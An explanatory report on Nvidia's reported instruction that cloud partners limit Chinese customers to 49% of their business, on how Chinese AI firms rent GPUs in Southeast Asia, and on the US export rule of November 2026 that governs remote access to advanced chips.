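# Effects of Nvidia's 49% limit on Chinese customers: cloud operators and Chinese AI developers

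## Why do Chinese AI companies rent Nvidia chips outside China?

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors on which developers train and run AI models. The US government does not let it sell the best ones to China. Until November 2026, US export law generally allowed Chinese companies to rent the same processors in Malaysia or Thailand and use them over the internet, and many did. According to a Financial Times report of 3 November 2026, Nvidia then told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers, leaving at most 49% for Chinese ones (the "49% limit"). In *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Downing (2026) described two ways for China to get Nvidia computing power, renting abroad and buying the weaker processors that the US government still permits, and judged that supply from both was running short.

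### Chips, training and running a model

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Nvidia first made GPUs to draw three-dimensional scenes in video games, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). GPUs also suit AI because most of the work in a neural network is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a GPU can split that work into small pieces and do them at the same time.

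To train a model, a developer feeds it text or images, measures how far off its predictions are, and slightly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The developer repeats this an enormous number of times. One chip has too little memory and is too slow for this. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that analysts now use as a unit of measure, holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the model alone would take seventy H100s. Training adds working data that needs still more memory. To finish in weeks or months, developers spread the calculation over thousands of GPUs, each with its own share of the model or the data. The GPUs have to exchange results at every step, so slow links between them delay the whole group. A company that wants to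 train a large model therefore needs exclusive use of a large block of fast chips for some time, normally in one place.

Weaker chips can run a finished model (inference) reasonably well because each user's request is separate, a small group of chips can answer it, and the speed at which a chip reads its memory often matters more than its raw arithmetic speed. Data-centre staff told the Chinese magazine Caijing that many Chinese AI companies had settled on "train abroad, run at home", with heavy training jobs done in overseas data centres and the lighter work of answering users done in China. Their comments appeared in an August 2026 article carried by 华尔街见闻 as *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*.

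### What Washington restricted, and what it left open

The US began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. The rules set thresholds for arithmetic performance and the speed of links to other chips, and Nvidia's A100 exceeded both. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for Chinese buyers, with roughly the same arithmetic performance as the A100 and H100 but slower links. The US restricted those too in October 2023. Nvidia next made the H20, which had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic performance but very fast memory, so it was good for running models but poor for training them. Nvidia sold the H20 in China until April 2025. In April 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated how many of each chip China had bought.

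| Nvidia chip | Legal sale to China | Estimated number bought | In H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | After October 2023 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. This measure undervalues the H20 for running models, as ChinaTalk points out, but it gives a fair idea of how little training power China could buy legally.

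In 2026 the US government loosened its restrictions on selling the H200 to China in return for 25% of the sales. China Money Network reports that US conditions complicated the approvals and that the Chinese government was hesitant about the purchases. The newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained restricted. Domestic production can't quickly make up the shortfall either. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in AI computing power. A Chinese developer that wanted a large number of Blackwell chips could buy smuggled ones or rent them outside China.

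Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips abroad because US export controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it", as the investor Stephen Wu told the news agency AFP. The legal basis for that distinction predates the AI boom. In October 2008, an inquirer asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, whether selling computing capacity over a network counted as exporting. BIS (2009) answered that it did not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

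BIS attached two exceptions. A provider that sent the customer controlled software or technical manuals would be exporting those items. A US person also still needed a licence to provide a service that they knew would directly help to make chemical or biological weapons, or missiles in certain countries. Neither exception covered training a commercial language model.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (November 2014) answered an inquiry about online shops whose customers use a program on the seller's server without downloading it. Applying its earlier reasoning, BIS said that the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, so nobody has exported the software. The opinion was about programs, not processors, but lawyers have read it as confirming the 2009 position. The law firm Wiley does so in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing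 Capabilities* (2026), and concludes that before November 2026 a data centre could lawfully give remote access to customers in countries where the chips themselves could not be sent without a licence.

Caijing lists three things that could still bring penalties: renting controlled computing power without a licence while on a US sanctions or trade blacklist, hiding the real customer behind a shell company or false papers, and moving the chips on to China.

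The US government knew about the gap and for years did not close it. The "AI diffusion rule", a worldwide scheme of chip controls, would have treated leasing restricted computing power to Chinese customers as a violation, according to TechSpot. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that BIS could also have attached conditions on remote access to its chip export licences and had not done so. It suspects that the government allowed rentals on purpose, to see what Chinese technology companies were doing, keep customers for American suppliers, and have something to withdraw later. Carnegie infers this from the government's inaction, which internal disagreement or slowness could also explain.

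In 2026 the US government moved toward restricting Chinese companies' remote access to Nvidia chips. In January the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a Remote Access Security Act, which would treat cloud access like a shipment of chips, but in August the bill was still before the Senate. In July the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had trained on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by early August BIS was mapping how Chinese companies legally rent chips overseas. On 6 November, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reported that American law still did not restrict cloud providers from selling computing power to Chinese companies. BIS ended that general freedom with a rule that took effect on 19 November.

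### How a rental works

When Chinese AI companies rent chips in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, the chips sit in a building owned by a data-centre operator, which finds the land, secures electricity and cooling, and leases out the space. Operators often sign a long lease with a large tenant first, then borrow the construction money against the expected rent (황, 2026, *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*). The Singapore operator DayOne, for example, secured about $3.67 billion in additional financing in October 2026 to expand in Johor. One customer, which Reuters took to be TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance, had supplied 69% of DayOne's revenue in the first half of the year.

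The chips usually belong to a non-Chinese company in a country where Nvidia is allowed to ship them. The company buys GPU servers and installs them in a data center. TechSpot notes that US rules did not prohibit such a company from reselling access to the chips as a cloud service.

In the simplest arrangement, the owner of the chips leases space and power from the operator, and the Chinese company rents a set number of GPUs from the owner for a set number of months under a separate contract. Sometimes the Chinese company is the operator's tenant, as ByteDance appears to be at DayOne. In either case, the GPUs stay in Johor, and engineers can log in to them from Shenzhen.

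Chinese AI developers can carry training data abroad on hard drives instead of sending it over a network. Asia Times cites a Wall Street Journal report from June 2025 about four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data centre. At eight GPUs per server, a common arrangement, that would be about 2,400 chips. The newspaper found no apparent breach of any law.

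The delay on the connection to China does not seem to prevent Chinese companies from using overseas chips for large-scale training, although a ChinaTalk article argues that it probably does. The GPUs must exchange data quickly with each other inside the data centre, but the user in China only has to send a job and collect the result. A reader made a similar objection to the article in the comments, and suggested that restrictions on taking Chinese user data out of the country were the more serious obstacle.

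Three kinds of company sell into this market, and the 49% limit reaches each of them differently.

GPU rental firms, often called "neoclouds", buy GPUs and rent out their computing power. They depend on Nvidia for GPUs and may depend on Chinese companies for income, so an instruction from Nvidia about which customers to serve affects them directly.

Data-centre operators such as DayOne lease out buildings, power and cooling. An operator that buys no GPUs is affected by Nvidia's limit only if a tenant rents less space or leaves. This arrangement is the norm in Southeast Asia. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) finds that companies built only 16% of the region's data centres for their own use, while the other 84% lease space to tenants. In the US, self-built centres make up 48% of working capacity.

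The large US cloud companies, or "hyperscalers", own both buildings and chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and all of them except Meta are major cloud providers. Their customers are spread around the world, so Chinese companies are unlikely to account for anywhere near half their sales, though none of the four largest American cloud providers would give ChinaTalk the share. The share at a single site can be quite different from the company's overall share. A cluster in Johor that involves Oracle and ByteDance is the largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of overseas capacity.

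### The size of the trade before November 2026

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and other large Chinese companies were training AI models in Southeast Asian data centres to use Nvidia's high-end chips. The data-centre building boom was already well under way. An August 2026 article in the magazine Caijing cited figures from the research firm Structure Research showing that customers had contracted for less than 400 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Johor at the end of 2023, and for more than 2,300 by the time of the article.

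It is uncertain how much of this capacity serves Chinese companies, because nobody publishes lists of tenants. Counting only known owners and tenants, Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is owned or rented by Chinese companies. The figure would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese. She puts the share above 45% for Malaysia and Thailand.

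Discussions of these rentals often cite two large sums, but neither measures the rentals themselves. In 2026 Thailand approved an 842 billion baht ($24.8 billion) TikTok project to add servers in the country, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). That is the project's total investment, and part of it may well serve TikTok's own users in the region. Chen Jingwei, a data-centre specialist whom Yicai interviewed, says Chinese companies are building there to meet strong local demand from e-commerce as well as to get round the chip ban. The *Analysis Report on Computing Power Center Service Providers in Southeast Asia* (2026), by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a Chinese research institute, forecasts that the region's market for computing-centre services will grow from $8.7 billion in 2025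 to more than $10 billion in 2026. That forecast covers six countries and customers of every nationality, and it includes ordinary cloud services for local businesses.

ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies had access to computing power equivalent to 2.8 million H100s in April 2026, about an eighth of the world's total. It broke down the 2.8 million as follows:

| Source of computing power | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 
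|---|---|
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |

On these medians, 36% of China's computing power lay abroad. The remote figure is the least certain of the four. ChinaTalk assigned a range to each overseas cluster it knew of, added a multiplier for those it did not, and got a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. With the other three rows held fixed, the share abroad could be anywhere from a quarter to a half. A colleague estimated the total from the needs of Chinese models and got almost the same number, which gives some support to the 2.8 million total but not to the split.

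The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimates a lower share, 23% in 2026 and perhaps 32% in 2027, according to figures Garcia Herrero cites. The disagreement may be mostly about China's total computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's use of foreign clouds at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, close to ChinaTalk's median, and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If 1 million is 23%, China's total would be about 4.3 million, about 50% more than ChinaTalk counted in the spring. According to Garcia Herrero, about two-thirds of Chinese demand for rented computing power overseas goes to Southeast Asia.

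## What did Nvidia tell its cloud partners, and how would the 49% limit work?

The Financial Times reported the 49% limit on 3 November, citing five people familiar with the matter. Stan (2026) summarises that report in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*: Nvidia's sales force and regional teams passed on the instruction orally, it applies only to new contracts, and Nvidia had not imposed such a restriction before.

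InternetUA's *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same article, adds that Nvidia told its customers about the limit over "recent months". The limit therefore predates the news of it, and some cloud companies may have been working under it since the summer or early autumn. It applies to Nvidia's customers worldwide, including those with no data centres in Asia, but does not apply to existing leases.

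All the evidence for the limit comes from this one article. Other outlets repeated it without finding other sources, and there is no document to check because Nvidia apparently did not put the requirement in writing. When AFP asked about the limit, Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it, and said only, in general terms, that US policy encourages cloud providers to build on American technology. Nvidia could have denied a false report, but companies often refuse to discuss their sales terms, so its answer is weak evidence either way. An unnamed Singapore company treated the limit as real and expected to lose business if Nvidia enforced it strictly, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026).

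### Pressure on Nvidia before the limit

Nvidia spent much of 2026 under pressure over where its chips ended up. Stan notes that earlier in the year, US prosecutors charged several senior employees of Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American company that builds Nvidia chips into servers, with smuggling about $2.5 billion of Nvidia AI servers into China. Smuggling cases often involve little-known trading firms, but this one involved senior employees of one of the best-known server makers, which made it harder for Nvidia to argue that established partners were safe.

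In July Nvidia more than halved the number of Asian customers cleared to buy its AI chips and introduced tougher vetting in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia builds a white list*. To get on the new "white list", a company has to pass Nvidia's checks that it will not transfer the hardware to China.

The cut seems to have worked, at least in part. ServerNews reports that it reduced smuggling into China and that Chinese technology companies ran short of advanced chips. It cites a set of Nvidia B300 accelerators, a recent Blackwell model, that sold in China for 18.5 million yuan ($2.8 million), more than four and a half times the official price of $600,000 elsewhere.

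Chinese companies then looked harder for computing power they could rent abroad. According to ServerNews, Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, agreed to rent 100,000 advanced chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance secured access to 36,000 through Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company. If a server with eight GPUs costs $600,000, the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro smuggling case would buy roughly 4,200 servers, or 33,000 GPUs. The servers in that case were probably a mix of models at different prices, so the real number could be quite different. Still, ByteDance's legal contract with Aolani alone seems to have provided about as many chips as the whole alleged smuggling operation.

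The white list controlled who could buy Nvidia's chips but did not restrict such contracts, so an approved buyer in Johor could rent all of its chips to a company in Beijing. The 49% limit is Nvidia's first reported attempt to influence who uses the chips after the sale. Congress and BIS were already looking at these rentals. Nvidia has not publicly explained the limit, but it may have hoped to make a stricter law less likely.

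A 49% limit would also have cost Nvidia much less than a ban. GPU rental firms buy chips partly because Chinese companies want to rent them, so Nvidia earns money from Chinese demand even when it sells nothing to China. A limit just under half lets Nvidia keep most of that income and tell Washington that its cloud partners mainly serve customers in other countries.

### What the reported terms leave open

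The instruction sounds precise, but a cloud company that wanted to follow it would have to ask Nvidia several questions first.

An operator would need to know what the 51% is a share of. The summaries of the Financial Times article use the word "services", which could mean money, chips or time. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* treats it as a share of an operator's overall business, which the operator must now track. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, calls it a revenue threshold.

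The choice can decide whether a company complies. Imagine a rental firm with 1,000 GPUs. Chinese companies have reserved 450 new ones around the clock at $7 an hour. Other customers rent the remaining 550, which are older, for $3 an hour, and on average use them half the time. Over a month of 30 days, the Chinese share comes out as follows:

| Measure | Chinese customers | Other customers | Chinese share |
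|---|---|---|---|
| Chips assigned | 450 | 550 | 45% |
| Chip-hours rented | 324,000 | 198,000 | 62% |
| Revenue | $2.27 million | $0.59 million | 79% |

The firm is within the limit if Nvidia counts chips and far above it if Nvidia counts revenue. Chinese AI developers mostly want the newest chips in large blocks for long periods, so their share of revenue will often be higher than their share of chips.

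The limit's effect also depends on whether Nvidia counts all of a company's sales or only its GPU rentals. Many cloud companies also host websites, store files and run ordinary business software. If those sales count, a company with enough of them could rent nearly all its GPUs to Chinese developers and stay under 49%.

The reports do not say whether the limit applies to a whole company or to each site. If a provider with ten data centres of equal size filled one of them with Chinese customers, its Chinese share would be 10% across the company but 100% at that site. The difference matters most for the large American cloud companies. Oracle's deal with Tencent is very large for a rental firm, but it would hardly bring the Chinese share of Oracle's worldwide sales near the limit.

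"New contracts" is ambiguous too. It could mean a cloud company's contracts with its customers or its contracts to buy chips from Nvidia. InternetUA writes that existing leases are exempt, which suggests the customer contracts. But Nvidia isn't a party to those, and it can most easily set conditions when a cloud company orders more chips. If the limit applies to chip purchases, a company would have to promise 51% of each new batch to non-Chinese customers, or perhaps bring its whole business under the limit before it could place an order.

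The limit also depends on which customers count as Chinese. A company might count because it is headquartered or registered in China, or because Chinese shareholders control it. These tests give different results for a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, or for a start-up whose Chinese founders moved it abroad. It is also unclear whether Hong Kong companies count, or whether TikTok counts when it uses servers in Thailand for Thai users. An American address may not settle the question either. *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026) covers Chinese connections among Nvidia's own partners in the US. The US government later chose a headquarters test for its November rule, but nobody has reported that Nvidia used the same test.

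The Financial Times article, as other outlets relay it, also mentions no penalty. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) comes closest, reporting that before the US rule Nvidia had said it would not sell chips to customers that rent more than 50% of their GPU capacity to Chinese firms. That would answer two of the questions, since the measure would be GPU capacity and the penalty would be the loss of future chips. However, Faisal gives no source or date for the statement, and it is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's refusal to confirm anything to AFP. The different figure is less of a problem, because "at least 51%" may just be a salesperson's way of saying "more than half".

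### How much business a firm would have to change

Suppose that Nvidia counts revenue across the whole company, and that an operator earns 70% of its revenue from Chinese customers. That share is not extreme, since DayOne depends on one customer, apparently ByteDance, to about the same degree, although the limit may not apply to DayOne because it leases out buildings.

To bring its Chinese share down to 49%, the operator could do one of the following:

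- Add about 43 of non-Chinese business. Its total rises to 143, and 70 is 49% of that.
- Drop about 41 of Chinese business. It keeps 29 from Chinese customers and 30 from others, and shrinks to 59% of its former size.
- Replace 21 of Chinese business with 21 from other customers, which leaves the total at 100.

The third way looks cheapest for an operator whose chips are all in use, because it needs no new hardware. But the operator would have to find the other customers, and either end contracts that Nvidia reportedly left in place or wait for them to expire.

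If only new contracts count, the operator can keep all its current customers. It just has to match every 49 of new Chinese sales with 51 of new sales to others. Its overall Chinese share then falls slowly as it grows:

| New sales | Chinese business | Total business | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 100 | 70% |
| 100 | 119 | 200 | 59.5% |
| 300 | 217 | 400 | 54% |
| 900 | 511 | 1,000 | 51% |

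After growing tenfold, the operator would still make most of its sales to Chinese companies while following the instruction. Those sales would have risen from 70 to 511.

The limit could hurt more, though, once the old contracts expire. Suppose Chinese customers' contracts worth 70 expire and other customers' contracts worth 30 continue. If a renewal counts as a new contract and Nvidia applies the limit to all of the operator's business, the operator can renew only about 29. If Nvidia applies the limit only to new contracts, the operator can renew all 70, provided that it also signs about 73 of new business with non-Chinese customers. How soon the limit affects an operator therefore depends on the length of its existing leases. An operator with five-year leases might be unaffected until the end of the decade, while one that rents by the month would have to act almost immediately.

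An operator at the limit can sell about 96% as much to Chinese companies as it sells to everyone else (49 divided by 51). This sets no fixed ceiling, so an operator that doubles its sales to American and European customers can also double its sales to Chinese ones. The AI industry has been growing fast enough to make that realistic. The limit mainly slows firms that specialise in Chinese customers and have trouble finding others.

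Chinese customers could also move between providers. Suppose a second company earns 5 from Chinese customers and 95 from others. If the first operator drops Chinese customers worth 41 and the second takes them on, the second company's Chinese share rises to 33%. Both companies are then under the limit, and Chinese companies rent as much as before. Merging the two companies would have a similar result without any customer moving, because their combined Chinese share would be 37.5%.

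Southeast Asia seems to have some room for this. Garcia Herrero estimates that Chinese companies hold about a third of the working capacity there, which implies that many operators are well below 49%. But the second company would need unused chips, and few companies had many in 2026. A Chinese developer that needs thousands of linked GPUs in one place can't easily split its training job among five providers that each have a little space left. So the limit could delay large training runs even if the total amount of rented computing power stays the same.

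### Why an oral instruction can work

Nvidia can enforce the limit without a contract clause as long as its customers want more chips than it can supply. It decides who gets chips and when, and it can move a firm down the queue without giving a reason. GPU rental firms have to keep buying because new chips do more work for the same electricity, customers ask for them, and the rent for old ones falls. A firm that gets its next order six months after its competitors may lose its best customers to them.

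Refusing a customer also costs Nvidia little during a shortage, because another will buy the same chips. If supply caught up with demand, each refusal would cost Nvidia a sale, and its salespeople would have more reason to overlook a high Chinese share.

Nvidia also has financial influence over some of these firms. According to Faisal, it has disclosed possible purchase commitments to neoclouds of up to $32 billion. They take effect only if the operator secures financing, installs the equipment and gets Nvidia's approval, so a firm that hopes for such a commitment has a reason to follow Nvidia's wishes on other matters. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November that the company would be "disciplined and selective" in its support, though she was speaking about neoclouds in general, not Chinese customers.

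Nvidia has less influence over chips it has already sold. An operator that owns 5,000 GPUs and does not plan to buy more could ignore the instruction and rent all of them to Chinese companies. That may be one reason Nvidia limited the instruction to new contracts. Another may be that operators had signed their existing contracts in good faith and had often borrowed against the income.

Nvidia may prefer an unwritten rule because it can change the percentage, make exceptions for an important customer, or drop the limit without announcing a reversal. It may also want to avoid creating a document that a Chinese regulator or a disappointed customer could use against it. The disadvantages for cloud companies are fairly clear. These companies have no written terms to show a bank or ask a lawyer to interpret. Two regional teams could explain the limit differently, and a company that followed one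 explanation would have nothing in writing to rely on if Nvidia later preferred the other.

### Why compliance is hard to check

Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, so its chips may pass through several companies before they reach the people who use them. Nvidia knows how many GPUs it ships, but it has to ask the cloud company which customers rent them.

The cloud operator may not know who ends up using its GPUs either. Suppose a firm in Singapore rents 1,000 GPUs from an operator in Johor and sublets them to a developer in Hangzhou. The operator would record the customer as Singaporean. Unless the contract forbids subletting or requires the Singaporean firm to name its own customers, the operator has no particular reason to find out about the developer. It may prefer not to, because counting those GPUs as rented to a Chinese customer could put it over the limit.

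Subsidiaries cause a similar problem even when nobody is hiding anything. A Chinese group can sign a contract through a company in Singapore, Ireland or the US that has its own offices, staff and bank account. That company's engineers may really be in Singapore, so the location of their computers proves little about who owns it. The operator would have to trace the ownership of every large customer, and check again whenever ownership changes.

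Nvidia also cannot concentrate on a few countries. ServerNews has also reported that Datasection, a Japanese neocloud, was to provide Tencent with tens of thousands of B200 and B300 chips, and that the Chinese company INF Tech used Blackwell chips through an Indonesian cloud. A worldwide limit makes sense given such cases, but Nvidia's teams would have to check hundreds of customers under many different company laws.

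Even an accurate figure can go out of date, because an operator's Chinese share can rise without any new Chinese contract. If an operator earns 49% of its revenue from Chinese customers and loses a European customer that provided 20%, the Chinese share rises to 61%. The reported terms do not specify whether the operator would then have to drop Chinese customers, or whether it only had to meet the limit on the day it signed its contracts. Averaging the share over a year would reduce such jumps, but would also let an operator rent all its capacity to a Chinese developer for a few months of intensive training.

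An operator orders chips for a new data centre long before it opens, so there may be nothing yet to measure against the limit. At that stage the operator can only tell Nvidia whom it expects to serve. If the expected American customer does not turn up and a Chinese one offers to pay in advance, the operator will be under strong pressure to accept, especially if it has loans to repay.

According to InternetUA, Nvidia's sales departments and regional teams monitor compliance. They know the customers best, but they too have mixed incentives, because their job is to sell chips and a strict check could lose them a sale. None of the accounts mentions an outside auditor or a separate compliance team for the limit.

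Faisal, citing the technology news site The Information, reports that by late November Nvidia had begun requiring neoclouds to list their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre falls behind schedule. Faisal attributes the new checks to the US export rule that took effect on 19 November, so they are not evidence of how Nvidia enforced the 49% limit before then. They would help to enforce both the rule and the limit. A list makes it harder for an operator to claim it didn't know who its direct customers were, but it won't reveal a subtenant unless the operator knows about it and chooses to report it.

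Some sellers of Nvidia chips have since gone further than the 49% limit. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report of 26 November that sellers had told neoclouds they would supply no GPUs if any capacity went to Chinese companies. By then, the US rule had given sellers legal reasons to be careful. A complete ban is also simpler to apply than a percentage limit. The seller still has to find out who the customers are, but it can refuse supply after confirming one Chinese customer, and nobody has to agree on how to measure the Chinese share of capacity.

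## What did the US government's November 2026 rule add to Nvidia's limit?

On 19 November 2026, sixteen days after the Financial Times reported the 49% limit, a US export rule took effect that covers much of the same trade. Anyone who supplies advanced AI chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a US licence if they know the data centre will give Chinese companies more than a fixed amount of computing power. The rule also covers data centres' existing services, which Nvidia's limit reportedly did not. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a separate licence.

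*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule, is dated 15 November. BIS filed the text for public inspection the next day and published it on 19 November. It is an "interim final rule", so companies must obey it while BIS is still collecting comments. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027 and may change the text afterwards. According to the announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, although BIS normally drafts export rules itself.

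The rule uses the term "super intelligence", or "SI", for what most people call AI, because an executive order changed the government's terminology. It covers the chips that companies use now, not a future kind of machine.

### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang's resignation

BIS announced the rule a few days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned around 12 November. He left after reports of an affair with a suspected Chinese spy who had worked at Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner. Huang admitted the affair, as Huamani and Madhani report in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026), but nobody has proved the espionage allegation against the woman.

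Megaspeed was suspected of illegally diverting advanced chips to China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes another suspicion, that it had sold Chinese companies remote access to US chips. Before the November rule, only the diversion would clearly have broken US law.

The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. BIS had been studying Chinese rentals since the summer. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, published before the announcement, cited two people familiar with the process and noted that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. Officials may still have made some provisions stricter at the last minute.

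Huang was away for less than two weeks. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the board voted unanimously on 23 November to bring him back as president, chief executive and director, a few days after its chair had told investors it did not intend to. President Trump had called for his return and took credit for it. Trump also relayed an assurance from the attorney general that officials had no evidence of Huang breaking the law, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). That statement was about Huang and does not settle the allegations against Megaspeed or its former employee. A committee of Nvidia's independent directors is continuing its own investigation.

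### How the worldwide control works

Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's processors, but they use American technology, so US export law still applies to the processors after they reach Malaysia. BIS can therefore regulate a data centre in Johor even if it has no American owner.

The rule uses this power over the chips and does not redefine renting as exporting. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS has narrowed its older opinions on cloud computing but not completely overturned them.

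A supplier needs a licence under the worldwide control when all of the following are true:

1. The product is an advanced AI chip, a computer that contains one, or related software or technology.
2. The product is going to a data centre that will provide computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. China includes Hong Kong here.
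3. The computing power provided to those companies exceeds 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's computing power.
4. The supplier has "knowledge" of this at the time of the transaction.

BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule does not ban the trade outright. The control applies to exports from the US, later shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within one country.

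US export law normally exempts foreign-made products that contain only a small share of US content. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), that exemption doesn't apply to a server made in Taiwan, for example, if it contains a covered US chip, however small the chip's share of the server's value.

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is very probably true, and the authorities can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out. An operator in Johor that rents GPUs to a Singapore firm might prefer not to ask who uses them. Not asking could keep a Chinese subtenant out of the operator's figures under Nvidia's limit, but it could count as evidence against the operator under the rule. The rule also covers indirect access, so the Singapore firm's customer in Hangzhou counts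 even though the operator has no contract with it.

The headquarters test settles some of the cases that Nvidia's reported instruction left open. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, for example, counts as Chinese because its ultimate parent is in China. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a US licence to sell the chips to such subsidiaries, even outside China, and BIS confirmed this in May 2026, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). But the subsidiary could still rent as many chips as it liked from another company in the same city. The November rule removes most of this difference between buying and renting.

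A start-up whose founders left China and set up a parent company in Singapore seems to pass the headquarters test. But the rule also calls for data centres, foundries and chip exporters to check customers for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. An operator that finds a large Chinese shareholder would have to work out whether the Singapore headquarters is real.

**Later changes of use.** Suppose a rental firm in Japan buys 5,000 chips for a local customer, and the supplier needs no licence. A year later that customer leaves and a company in Beijing wants to rent the chips. They stay in the same racks, but US export law treats a change in an item's end use as a transfer within the country. If the new service exceeds the threshold, it needs a licence before it starts, even if the rental firm bought the chips second-hand and took no part in the original export.

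The duty to apply can fall on the owner of the chips, the operator of the data centre or another party making the transfer. This could be a large change for data-centre operators such as DayOne, which Nvidia's limit may not cover.

BIS counts data centres together if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so an operator can't necessarily avoid the threshold by dividing a Chinese customer's chips among several sites. Five linked sites with 200 H100s each for Chinese customers would count as one group of 1,000 and exceed the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and suggests that companies comment to BIS on how it counts linked sites.

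Five sites without fast links between them might each stay below the threshold. A developer could use them to run five independent experiments or to serve users in five places, but would struggle to train one large model across them. The definition therefore allows some dispersed use while making the most valuable kind of cluster hard to assemble without a licence.

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media app plays next. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception could matter a great deal to ByteDance, because TikTok depends on recommendations, and to Chinese shopping companies with customers in Southeast Asia.

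The exception will be hard to apply because the same GPUs can rank videos and train a language model. A data centre operator can usually see how much power and network traffic a tenant uses, but not what the tenant is calculating. The operator would need a contractual promise from the customer, some way to inspect the work, or both. The South Korean news report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) notes that the exception comes with conditions.

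### How many chips reach the threshold?

To calculate a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies the trillions of operations the chip can do per second by the number of bits in each operation. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia's specifications for the H100 give about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, not counting a faster mode for data with many zeros. Multiplying by eight gives a TPP of about 15,830. The H200 has more memory but the same arithmetic speed. The B200, a Blackwell chip, does about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

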